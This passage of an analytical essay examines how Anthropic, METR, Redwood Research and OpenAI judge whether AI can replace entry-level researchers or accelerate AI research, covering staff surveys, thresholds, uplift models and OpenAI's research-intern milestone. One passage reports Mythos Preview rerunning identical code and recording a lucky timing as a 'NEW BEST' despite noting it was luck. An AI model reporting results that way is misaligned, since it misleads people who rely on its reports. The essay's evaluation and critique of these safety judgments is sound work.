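The conclusion depends heavily on how often people say yes by mistake. If 10% do, instead of 5%, four yes answers become more likely for a model that can't do the job, and the chance that the model can do it falls to about 6%. Greenblatt's objection is therefore strongest when someone has checked that the people who said yes understood the question.

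A split vote could also reflect differences between fields. The Opus 4.6 survey asked people about their own field of work, so they could disagree and all be right. If a quarter of them worked in areas where Claude could do an L4's job, Claude would have met the standard in a quarter of the fields. Anthropic would still say the model had not crossed the threshold, because it expected many yeses from most or all parts of the company. But it would be strange to treat such a result as a clear no.

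Greenblatt agreed that Opus 4.5 was very likely below the threshold. He based this partly on METR's time horizons and on the assumption that the model wasn't a big departure from earlier ones, and he would have been much less sure with only the system card. He suggested lowering the cutoff and giving participants at least a week or two of access. He also suggested harder tests, made of tasks that take a person a week or two and that Anthropic's junior researchers can usually finish.

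For Opus 4.6, Anthropic dropped the majority rule and set no cutoff in advance, so outsiders could not know how many yes answers would have changed the company's conclusion. The old rule might have flagged Mythos Preview, since staff estimated its productivity boost at about fourfold on average. By then, Anthropic had moved to a new threshold based on the pace of AI progress.

### METR's review

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic relied mainly on the survey of 16 staff to argue that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR had access to the survey questions when it examined this argument in *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026).

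The answer options were a serious weakness. On the key question, whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in L4 within three months, the lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Somebody who thought the chance was 1% had to give the same answer as somebody who thought it was 45%. Even 16 such answers would not have ruled out that everyone at the company thought the model had a 40% chance of replacing an entry-level colleague by May. METR recommends adding an option such as "very unlikely (<1% chance)", or letting people enter any percentage.

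The wording may also have encouraged low answers. Anthropic called the survey "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", after the stricter safety level associated with the threshold, and told participants at the top that their answers would help rule that level in or out. The key question was in a table about the capabilities of a drop-in L4 "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", so an employee who did expect them had to contradict the heading. METR considers this a minor problem, since telling people what a survey is for isn't improper in itself.

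Anthropic contacted only the five people who had given answers other than "unlikely". It had some reason to, since several of their answers seemed inconsistent. For example, someone could hardly believe both that Claude was about to replace an L4 and that it probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. After the follow-up, Anthropic concluded that all five had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection.

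METR is concerned that employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a direct conversation than on a form. It saw summaries of the exchanges and found no sign of strong pressure. But even without pressure, checking only the positive answers can lower their number but not raise it. If two of the 11 people who said "unlikely" had also misread the question, nobody would have found out.

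One of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and counted the missing answer as a no. METR rated this a significant problem with how Anthropic had presented its evidence. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one didn't answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct this, so its updated review leaves the problem out of the assessment and describes it in an appendix.

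The sample of 16 was another weakness, though METR rates it as minor. METR was more worried that employees might not be able to answer such a question well, which a larger survey wouldn't fix. Its own experiments on AI and programmers' productivity had made it doubt that people accurately judge AI's effect on their work, and these employees also had to guess how much better a new model would perform with tools that didn't exist yet.

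METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of it automating an important field of research. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only had the evidence in the Risk Report. The evidence from public use did not exist when Anthropic decided to release the model. Such evidence for the next model, which may be much more capable, will also be available only after release.

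Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but it didn't, and it removed nothing from the review. METR wants to move away from this arrangement. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report also covers automated AI research. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the power to request an outside review of the August report and had not used it.

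### What Claude lacked compared with an L4

Despite their flaws, the surveys produced a useful list of the models' weaknesses. Staff thought that both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview struggled to manage an ambiguous week-long task by themselves and to understand the company's priorities. They also thought both models lacked taste, which for Opus 4.6 meant that it was poor at finding simple solutions.

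Opus 4.6 also missed the consequences of a code change when no test covered them, had trouble revising a plan after learning something new, and lost track of things in large codebases. For Mythos Preview, staff also reported weaknesses in checking its work, following instructions, and "epistemics", Anthropic's term for roughly how well it judges what the evidence supports. An outside group noticed similar faults when it tested an early version of Mythos Preview on an unpublished machine learning problem. The model found four of the five key insights, which might have taken an experienced engineer up to a week, but it judged its own ideas poorly, tested them too little, and was overconfident about its conclusions.

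None of these weaknesses is a lack of technical knowledge or speed. Several participants thought Opus 4.6 had enough "raw power" for the job, and with some hand-holding it sometimes finished in less than a day what would take an L4 a week. A new hire doesn't know the company's priorities either, but soon learns them. Following instructions and checking one's work are so basic that they would hardly appear on a job ladder.

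Replacing an L4 is also likely to get harder for Claude as the job changes. Anthropic's hiring managers have put more weight on autonomy and judgment, the same qualities that staff found lacking in the models. If Claude takes over most of an L4's coding, the company will hire L4s for the remaining work. A later model could then be better than Mythos Preview at everything an L4 did in 2025 and still be unable to replace an L4 hired in 2027.

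Anthropic published three examples of Mythos Preview failing in ways that Anthropic thought its researchers and engineers would not. In one, a user asked the model to make a program run faster. The model went on to run about 160 more experiments, most of them reruns of identical code. The program's typical time was about 7.58 microseconds, but one run took 7.473, and the model recorded this as a "NEW BEST". Its notes on the reruns include the words "same code, lucky measurement".

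The record time was about two standard deviations below the typical one. If the timings follow a normal curve, a single run has a 2.3% chance of being at least that fast by luck. If the model reran the same code 100 times, the chance of getting at least one such result was:

1 − 0.977^100 = 0.90

A junior researcher who had never studied statistics might make this mistake and stop after a colleague explained it. Mythos Preview had already noted that the measurement was lucky, so it had the relevant knowledge. Anyone who read only the final figure would have thought there was an improvement when there was none.

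Anthropic found the three examples by searching internal reports of problems with Claude, so they show what kinds of mistakes the model made but not how often. Several employees had worked full-time on such problems for months, and the company doubted that persistent feedback or better ways of drawing out the model's abilities would generally fix them. If that is right, three months of better tools would not have turned Mythos Preview into an L4. Better tools can still help a lot with well-defined tasks. In one test of speeding up code, experimental software raised Opus 4.6's best speedup over the starting program from 190x to 427x.

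Later models may have overcome some of these obstacles. METR's November 2026 results on week-long tasks suggest that task length is less of an obstacle than it was in April, though they are weaker evidence that models handle ambiguity better.

### Why Anthropic finds its judgment hard to document

Anthropic based its decision about Mythos Preview mainly on staff's experience of using the model in their daily work, not on the survey. The model did not seem close to substituting for the company's researchers and engineers, especially senior ones. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees such decisions, reached this judgment by talking to employees and observing how research was going. Anthropic says of the judgment that it is "inherently difficult to make its basis legible" because the model does so well on any task that is clear enough and easy enough to check to serve as a formal test.

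This is a plausible explanation. To publish a convincing test, a company needs clear instructions and a reliable way to score the results, and models are best at tasks with both. The remaining obstacles to replacing an L4 are therefore likely to be in work that is hard to score. An employee may notice after a month that Claude keeps solving slightly the wrong problem, but the company would find it difficult to turn that into a number that outsiders can check.

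However, Anthropic could give the same explanation if its judgment were wrong, and staff impressions have been wrong before. In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, some employees reported that it had made major research contributions by itself. Anthropic investigated and found that the contributions were real, but smaller than people had first thought, or different. It acknowledges that it focused on checking positive claims, as it did when it followed up the Opus 4.6 survey, so it could more easily have missed cases where staff underrated the model.

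Anthropic could publish what it expects of an L4's work, much as Epoch did with its rubrics, so that other people would at least know the standard. It could then give Claude assignments that L4s have already done, and ask the L4s' managers to grade both sets of results without knowing which were Claude's. Some assignments would be too secret to publish in detail, and grading a month of work would take managers a lot of time.

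A trial period would test more directly than a survey whether Claude could replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic could give Claude an L4's position for three months, with the usual manager and no extra help, and then ask the manager whether to keep it in the job. The trial would also show how much of the manager's time Claude needed, which survey respondents can easily overlook when they are used to correcting the model all day.

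## From replacing a hire to speeding up research

By the time Anthropic surveyed its staff about Mythos Preview, its safety policy no longer depended on whether Claude could replace an entry-level researcher. Since March 2025 the policy had had two thresholds for AI research, one for automating entry-level work and a higher one for dramatically speeding up AI progress. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was getting harder to confidently rule out that a model had reached the lower threshold, and that doing so took more subjective judgment than it would like. Two weeks later it rewrote the policy, and the current version has no entry-level threshold.

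The pace of progress is also closer to what Anthropic fears, because AI could advance faster than the company's safeguards without replacing any of its researchers. METR criticized the argument in Anthropic's February risk report for leaving out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

### The current threshold

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, the company considers the threshold met if it determines that either of two things is true:

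1. Its models could fully substitute for all of its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five.
2. AI progress has accelerated dramatically, for reasons that probably relate to the automation of AI research and development.

For the second condition, Anthropic must "observe or expect" overall AI capabilities to improve at twice the baseline rate. The baseline is the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research, or the fastest rate it has seen without them over at least three model generations, whichever is higher. It must also be plausible that automating research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, rather than more staff, more compute or a general rise in productivity. Finally, it must seem likely that progress will accelerate even more if the trend continues.

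Doubling the rate means making two years of normal progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much compute and algorithms that are three times as efficient, which together are worth a ninefold increase in compute. A year at double the rate would be worth 9 × 9 = 81 times as much. But faster research mainly improves the algorithms. If compute still grows only threefold, the algorithms have to make up the rest:

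81 / 3 = 27 = 3^3

They would have to improve as much in one year as they used to in three. After readers found an earlier wording ambiguous, Anthropic clarified in April that doubling its researchers' productivity would not count as doubling progress.

### Replacing people and speeding them up

Suppose a research project takes four weeks. A junior researcher spends a week writing the code, a senior researcher spends a week choosing the experiment and interpreting the results, and the experiment runs on the company's chips for two weeks. If an AI replaces the junior researcher and writes the code instantly, the project takes three weeks, so research goes 1.33 times as fast. The company could use the AI to start more projects at once, but they would all have to share the same chips.

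A different AI can't do either researcher's job but helps with every step. Both finish their work in half the time, and with the AI's help they find a way to run the experiment on half the compute. The project now takes two weeks, so research goes twice as fast even though the company still needs both people.

### The fourfold uplift figure

Staff in the Mythos Preview survey also estimated their uplift, or how much more they got done with AI than without it. The geometric mean of their answers was about 4x. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, compares this with the February figures for Opus 4.6, a median of 2x and a mean of 2.5x. A geometric mean is never higher than an ordinary mean, so the ordinary mean rose by a factor of at least 4 / 2.5 = 1.6 in about two months. Todd doubts the real uplift was as high as 4x. The survey was informal and leaned toward the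 heaviest users, and METR had found that software engineers greatly overestimate how much AI helps them.

Anthropic did not think a 4x uplift had doubled the pace of progress. In the system card, it estimated that doubling would take an uplift of about 40x. *Autonomy Threat Models*, a set of notes on the card, explains this by diminishing returns. Researchers who work four times as fast soon have more ideas than chips to test them on, and they use up the easy improvements sooner. Mythos Preview's capabilities were above the earlier trend, but Anthropic attributed this to advances by human researchers. According to *Section 2* of the same notes, Anthropic was less confident in ruling out the threshold than it had been for any earlier model.

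In its reply, *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research complains that outsiders could not tell what question the staff had answered, how long they had spent on it, or how much Anthropic believed the result. On a strong reading of the 4x figure, AI helps Anthropic as much as making all its technical staff four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. On a weaker reading, the staff would have needed four times as long to do last week's work without AI.

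The weaker reading can make a small benefit look large. Suppose an engineer spends three hours on essential work that AI doesn't help with, and one hour using AI to make charts that would take 13 hours by hand. The same work would take 16 hours without AI instead of four, so the uplift on this reading is 4x. But nobody would have spent 13 hours on those charts. If they are worth only as much to the company as two hours of the essential work, the engineer has done five hours' worth of work in four, and the useful uplift is 1.25x.

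Counting code has a similar problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025, but some of that code might not have been worth writing by hand.

Redwood guessed, with low confidence, that AI made Anthropic's staff about 1.55 times as fast in the strong sense and about 1.75 times as fast at research engineering. It thought well-informed employees would also put the figure closer to 1.5x than 4x.

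### How much uplift would double progress

Redwood also thought that Anthropic's 40x was much too high. It estimates the effect on progress in two steps:

A = L^0.55 × C^0.45

P = (2/3) × A + 1/3

L is how many times faster the researchers work, C is the increase in compute for experiments, A is how many times faster algorithms improve, and P is the overall pace of progress. Redwood attributes about two-thirds of progress to algorithms and the rest to larger training runs, which faster researchers do not affect. If researchers work four times as fast with the same compute, A is 2.14 and P is 1.76, which Redwood rounds to 1.75.

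The answer depends heavily on the exponent for labor. Redwood's best guess is 0.55, but it finds 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible too:

| Exponent for labor | Pace of progress with 1.55x uplift | Pace of progress with 4x uplift | Uplift needed to double progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.09x | 1.34x | 21x |
| 0.55 | 1.18x | 1.76x | 5.3x |
| 0.70 | 1.24x | 2.09x | 3.7x |

With the highest exponent, a true uplift of 4x would already have doubled progress. Even with the lowest exponent, doubling progress would take about half the uplift Anthropic said was needed. A better staff survey would therefore settle only part of the disagreement. The rest is about how much extra thinking can make up for a shortage of chips.

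Redwood also objected to Anthropic's argument in the card that, if AI had helped put Mythos Preview above the trend, the help came from earlier Claude models, which the card was not assessing. Redwood replied that this reasoning was backward, because if weaker models could cause a large acceleration, Mythos Preview should cause a larger one.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR then tried to measure the acceleration from inside Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR kept the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at the company between August 12 and October 29. METR interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. It took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analyzing the data. Lorica points out in *AI Is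 Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and disclose how much they depended on the removed evidence.

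METR's main conclusion is that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2x; neither 1.3x nor 3x would surprise it |
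| Growth in AECI since October 2025 | 1.9x (95% confidence interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
| AECI under other choices of analysis | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| AECI with models from all developers | 1.4x |

METR offers two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4x. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

Unreleased models make the acceleration clearer. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the released models alone are compatible with steady progress apart from a single jump at Mythos Preview, but the internal models rule out that explanation. Adding recent internal models also raised the estimate from about 1.7x to 1.9x.

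METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably contributed to its start in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. If AI is responsible for 80% of the increase from 1x to 1.9x, AI alone has raised the pace to:

1 + 0.80 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, also arrive at about 1.7x. This is below 2x, but Anthropic's threshold requires AI to account for a substantial part of the doubling, not all of it.

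These figures describe the pace of the company as a whole, so we can't use them to work out which roles Claude could fill or at what grade. They also come mostly from tasks with clear answers, where models do best. If Claude has improved more slowly at choosing research directions, AECI would not show it.

Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* how much faster Anthropic's researchers would have to work to double the pace of progress. She estimates that algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast. If labor and compute for experiments are equally important (an exponent of 0.5), the researchers' speedup has to be the square of that, or about 4x to 9x. She thinks they may need about 10x to keep up the faster pace after the easiest ideas are gone. Anthropic's staff informally report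 a speedup of about 12x from the company's internal models.

If doubling progress took a 40x uplift, as Anthropic estimated in April, staff working 12 times as fast could not have produced the pace METR found. The true uplift is probably below 12x, since people tend to overestimate their own. Either Anthropic's conversion was too pessimistic, or AI has sped up progress by less than METR thinks. The estimates of 1.1x and 1.4x leave the second possibility open, but Redwood and Cotra give reasons to favor the first.

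A 10x uplift in Cotra's sense also differs from hiring ten times as many people. She compares it to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes in the outside world, and doubts that any amount of hiring could have sped up Anthropic's research as much. A drop-in replacement for an L4 would let Anthropic add thousands of L4s, but somebody would still have to find useful work for them and wait for their experiments to finish.

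### Below the staff but past the threshold

In its 2026 system cards, Anthropic kept comparing its models with its staff. Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic judged that model "well below the capability level of our human engineers" and said METR's testing was consistent with this. For the next version, 5.1, Anthropic again used the words "well below", this time comparing the model with its researchers as well as its engineers. Neither comparison specifies a job grade, and a model well below the average engineer could still match some L4s. Fable 5.1 might also have much worse judgment than the staff but work much faster.

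Version 5.2 came out on November 9. METR (2026) had tested an early version by September 23, using ordinary access to the model and some information from Anthropic. METR found it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. The main evidence was its strong performance on Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a task based on a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR was uncertain but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. Anthropic could edit METR's summary, and METR approved the final text. The summary reflects what METR knew before it finished its longer assessment.

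Anthropic wrote in the 5.2 card that the model did not seem close to replacing all its researchers and engineers. It also judged that the model had not met the threshold as a whole, "though this assessment is uncertain". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, accepts the card's other main risk judgments but objects to this one, because only days earlier METR had put the acceleration at about 1.9x, and possibly as high as 3x. Mowshowitz also complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data for such decisions but then goes by "vibes".

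The objection is strong because the second condition concerns the pace of progress, and Anthropic can meet it without a model that could do a researcher's job. METR's estimate doesn't prove that the pace has doubled, since its range includes figures well below 2x. But the policy lets Anthropic act on what it expects, without waiting for proof.

Anthropic had been close to the threshold since the summer. The public version of its *Risk Report* (2026), from August, put the acceleration below a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was over two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk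 Report* (2026) concludes that the models of July 15 had plausibly crossed the threshold, though most of the researchers involved at both organizations leaned toward thinking they hadn't.

On November 10, the day after the 5.2 card, Anthropic stated in its filing to go public that it had met the threshold, even though its newest model was, by its own account, not close to replacing its research staff. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that Anthropic based the statement on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. The card and the filing can both be right, since the card assesses one model and the filing covers the direction of the company's research. Someone waiting for Claude to qualify for a researcher's job would have expected the announcement later.

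Relying on expectations makes sense because benchmarks show an acceleration only after the faster research has produced new models. Anthropic admitted in an earlier version of the filing that it had identified a significant acceleration only afterward. But expectations are harder for outsiders to check. Zinner notes that the filing doesn't specify the future models, how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or when. METR saw some of Anthropic's forecasts for future models but could not publish them.

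## Intern, mid-level, senior: job titles in company forecasts and launches

In 2026, Anthropic dropped the comparison with an entry-level researcher from its safety policy. OpenAI kept a job title, "automated research intern", as a research target. On September 6, 2026, it announced that it had reached this target in the month it had chosen almost a year earlier.

### How the intern got its definition

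In a livestream on October 28, 2025, OpenAI (2025) made two internal goals public. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wanted the company to have "quite capable" AI research interns by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. The interns would use a lot of computing power to meaningfully speed up the company's researchers. Sam Altman, the chief executive, called both goals plausible but said that OpenAI had "set goals and missed them miserably before". In a post the next day, reproduced in timkellogg.me's *Bluesky Thread* (2025), Altman added that the intern would run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs (AI chips).

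These descriptions gave no task length or success rate. Pachocki provided some of this detail in the spring of 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments* quotes him describing a system that could take on tasks "that would take a person a few days". The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code* reports his reply when a podcast host asked how OpenAI would know that it had an intern. He said an intern differs from a full researcher in how long it can work autonomously and how specific its instructions must be. Someone might give an intern a particular idea for improving the models, or ask it to run an evaluation differently. He did not expect any system that year to be able to handle an instruction like "Go solve alignment".

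The final definition appeared in the announcement itself, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

| Date | Research intern | Automated researcher, due March 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Meaningfully speeds up OpenAI's researchers, using a lot of compute | Delivers larger research projects autonomously |
| Spring 2026 | Does tasks that would take a person a few days, from specific instructions | Many agents that solve complex problems in several sciences independently |
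| June 2026 | | AI systems may do a considerable part of the research alongside OpenAI's staff |
| September 2026 | Does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days | Advances deep learning and alignment under human supervision |

Pachocki had mentioned tasks of a few days about six months earlier, and "well-defined" fits what he said on the podcast, so OpenAI did not make up the definition at the last minute. But the definition no longer requires the intern to speed anyone up, which was the main point in October. The word "including" also weakens it, since only some of the tasks now have to take a few days. OpenAI never said what share of the tasks the intern must complete or how much direction it may receive, so under a literal reading, a system that had finished a few three-day tasks with constant help would qualify.

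OpenAI's definition also lacks a reference group of human interns. It measures tasks by the time a skilled researcher needs, and most interns would presumably take longer, so the definition is stricter than the title suggests. It is less strict about project length, because a human intern may spend a whole summer on one project.

The target was also close to what existing trends implied. Pachocki said in the livestream that the models of the time could do tasks that took people about five hours. METR's estimate is that time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, and 313 days passed between the livestream and the announcement:

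5 hours × 2^(313 / 131) = 26 hours

That is a little over three eight-hour workdays. The calculation is rough, because Pachocki based his five-hour figure on contests such as the International Olympiad in Informatics rather than on METR's tasks. Still, anyone extending METR's trend would have predicted something like OpenAI's intern for about the same month, so OpenAI's success is weak evidence that its staff can forecast better than someone using the trend alone.

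### Evidence that bears on the definition

OpenAI's data on success rates are the most relevant. For each task that researchers gave an agent, an AI classifier estimated how long a person would take and whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI found that success rates generally rose between January and July 2026 for tasks of several lengths. However, the agents still needed "significant human steering", especially on more complex tasks. Over the last six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

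Those hours are the classifier's estimate of how long a person would take. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) mistakenly reports them as the time the agents took. Agents usually work faster than people, so the mistake makes the tasks sound larger than they were.

Eight hours is only one workday, and the definition mentions tasks of a few days. Suppose that half of the successful six-hour tasks need no help, and that the need for help arises at a constant rate. A three-day task is 24 hours of human work, so the share that needs no help is:

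0.50^(24 / 6) = 0.06

On these assumptions, people would have to step in on 94% of successful three-day tasks, on average 2.8 times each, or about once per day of human work. That would be normal supervision for a human intern, and the definition allows for human direction. But OpenAI counts a task the same way whether someone answered a quick question or spent an hour repairing the agent's code. An agent that often needs such repairs is much less useful than one that only asks questions.

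The classifier's results probably overstate the agents' performance somewhat, because OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, and models tend to do worse on work that is hard to check. But the data stop in July, and OpenAI's staff may have got a better model just afterward. Willison (2026), in *Research acceleration*, notes that the median researcher's spending on agents began to climb steeply in late July, and guesses that this was when employees gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

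Outsiders have since tested that model. In METR's November results, recent models including GPT-6 Astra completed clearly specified tasks of about a work week roughly half the time. That supports OpenAI's claim if an intern may fail that often, but the claim looks much weaker if the job requires reliability at ordinary work. Naam put the length of tasks inside OpenAI that models complete 80% of the time at about 12 minutes, and GPT-6 Astra fell short of the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

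### Evidence of how much people use the agents

The most widely repeated number is that OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every workday of human labor by mid-August. Kahn takes this to mean that agents produce more than three days of research output per human day. In fact it measures how long the agents ran, as Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, points out:

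3.1 × 8 hours = 24.8 agent-hours per human workday

A researcher who left a single agent running nonstop would log three agent-workdays every 24 hours. An hour of an agent's time may be worth several hours of a person's if the work succeeds, or nothing if the researcher discards the work, so 3.1 can't be converted into a number of interns. The figure does show how quickly usage grew, because before June the agents ran for less total time than the staff worked.

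Spending grew quickly too. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing per day, and those at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. Willison reads OpenAI's chart as showing almost nothing in February and about $150 in June. These figures are based on the prices an outside customer would pay, and OpenAI's own costs may be quite different. "Researcher" here also covers people who manage projects or build infrastructure. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that it also had much more compute than in 2025.

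These measures are some evidence that agents speed up researchers, which was the goal Pachocki first described for interns, because people would be unlikely to use agents this much if the agents only wasted their time. They don't show that an agent can do a particular task. OpenAI also expects research as a whole to speed up by less than the measures suggest, because the work that agents can't do becomes the bottleneck.

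OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work, using a scheme from Epoch AI that divides AI research into deciding, designing, building, running, analyzing and communicating. In January most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and experiment monitoring, but high-level planning was still a "minimal fraction".

The intern does not need to plan, because by definition it works on well-defined tasks under direction. Planning matters more for the automated researcher. But OpenAI counts tokens, the small pieces of text that a model produces, and this is a poor measure of planning. An agent can recommend dropping a line of research in one sentence, while the code for a single experiment may run to thousands of lines. OpenAI could better judge whether agents had begun to plan by counting how many decisions its researchers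 let them make.

The agents already seem to do more than an intern would when researchers need help with broken experiments. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for this, but attendance fell during 2026 as people took their problems to agents, and one team stopped holding the sessions. A human intern would normally bring questions to these sessions, and an experienced colleague would answer them.

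### OpenAI as its own examiner

Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and graded the result, and that nobody outside the company can check the work. Gear Live thinks the figures are probably accurate, but OpenAI could choose which ones counted.

OpenAI also had a reason to want a "yes", because a positive answer meant that it had kept a public promise while it was preparing to sell shares. A Chinese news report, Xinzhiyuan's *Altman Bets on 2028* (2026), notes that OpenAI confidentially filed a draft for its stock market listing on the same day in June that it published a roadmap featuring the automated researcher. Anthropic, by contrast, would have taken on obligations under its safety policy if it had found that Claude could replace an entry-level researcher.

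Gear Live would rather watch whether OpenAI releases better models faster than before. That is a sensible test of whether research has sped up, and METR did something similar at Anthropic. But it would not show whether an AI had reached the level of an intern, because OpenAI could also speed up its releases by buying more chips.

There is still a good case for publishing a dated target. Altman said the public should know what OpenAI is aiming for, even if it might "totally fail", because the potential effects are so large. In the livestream he also argued that naming a goal, defining it and setting a date is more useful than looking for a definition of AGI that satisfies everyone. *Quotes on OpenAI's timelines to automated research, safety* gives OpenAI some credit for sharing its plans. Because the plans were public, outsiders could notice that the September definition leaves out the speedup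 promised in October.

OpenAI could have made the goal much easier to check with little effort. In October 2025 it could have set aside 50 research tasks of known length, told an outside evaluator which ones, and announced what success rate, and with how much human help, would count as reaching the goal.

### Newman's conditions for a good milestone

Steve Newman considered how to write such goals in Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones*, when GPT-4 was still a leading model. He wants a milestone to meet four conditions:

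1. It is clearly defined and easy to evaluate.
2. It indicates real impact on the economy and society.
3. It measures the thing we care about directly, rather than through a proxy such as a bar exam.
4. Nobody can meet it with a "degenerate" solution, meaning a fluke or a trick that satisfies the wording but not the purpose.

His example of a degenerate solution is *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, a 1984 book by a simple program called Racter. The book would have counted as the first by an AI, although hardly anyone would have published it if a person had written it.

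OpenAI's intern comparison does well on the third condition because the tasks are real ones that researchers needed done. It probably does fairly well on the second, since faster AI research could have large effects. It does badly on the first because it specifies no success rate. This is also a problem for the fourth, since a single lucky success might be enough to count.

Some tasks take a long time only because they consist of many unrelated details, such as correcting every spelling mistake in the comments of a large program. Newman excludes such tasks from one of his proposals, a sliding scale much like OpenAI's definition, on which an AI independently completes software projects that take a skilled programmer one hour, eight hours, a month and so on. A researcher might need three days to sort 2,000 model outputs into categories by hand, and OpenAI's definition would count that as a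 three-day research task.

Newman also suggests a milestone based on job titles, which an AI meets when employers are seen to replace people in a given job with it, such as Google's level-3 engineers and then level 4. An employer's decision to stop hiring people for a job is better evidence than a company's description of its own model, but Newman points out that regulation and general friction can delay the replacement for years after the AI is good enough, and that some employers will replace people too early. He adds that the job will change as AI takes over parts of it, so the remaining level-3 engineers will be doing whatever AI can't. He calls such milestones "self-polluting".

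OpenAI's success rates may have the same problem. As agents improve, researchers give them harder tasks, which could hold the success rate down. OpenAI sorted the tasks by how long they would take a person, which corrects for part of this, but a six-hour task from August may still be vaguer than one from January.

Newman thought only two of his proposed milestones met every condition: getting a top result in the Putnam mathematics competition, and walking into a random house and doing the laundry.

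### The automated researcher of March 2028

OpenAI's next target is less clear, because its descriptions differ on whether the system works alone. In October 2025, OpenAI called it "fully automated". In the June 2026 roadmap, as Xinzhiyuan reports it, OpenAI believed that AI systems might be doing a considerable part of the research together with its staff by March 2028. In September, OpenAI described a researcher that "can work under human supervision".

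This could mean that OpenAI now expects less. But OpenAI also wants people to supervise its systems for safety, and would presumably insist on this even if the AI could manage without them. Outsiders could tell these two cases apart only if OpenAI reported how often supervisors corrected the AI's mistakes and how often they merely approved what it proposed.

Pachocki's two criteria, how long the system can work and how specific its instructions must be, would make a reasonable test. On length, METR's trend again gives a rough forecast. March 2028 is 18 months after the intern's announcement. If the intern can do three-day tasks and their length doubles every 3.6 months, METR's recent estimate, the system of March 2028 will manage:

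3 workdays × 2^(18 / 3.6) = 96 workdays

The slower doubling time of 131 days gives about 54 workdays. Either estimate, at two and a half to five months of work, would fit the "larger research projects" that Pachocki described in the livestream and be about as long as a human internship.

Progress on vague instructions is harder to extrapolate because nobody has a scale for it. OpenAI would clearly miss its target if, in March 2028, its researchers still had to supply every idea and the agents only carried them out, however long the agents could run. The target would clearly be met if a research manager could ask the agents for a better training method, come back three months later, and find that they had produced a working one about as often as a human researcher would have. OpenAI could declare success for many outcomes between these two.

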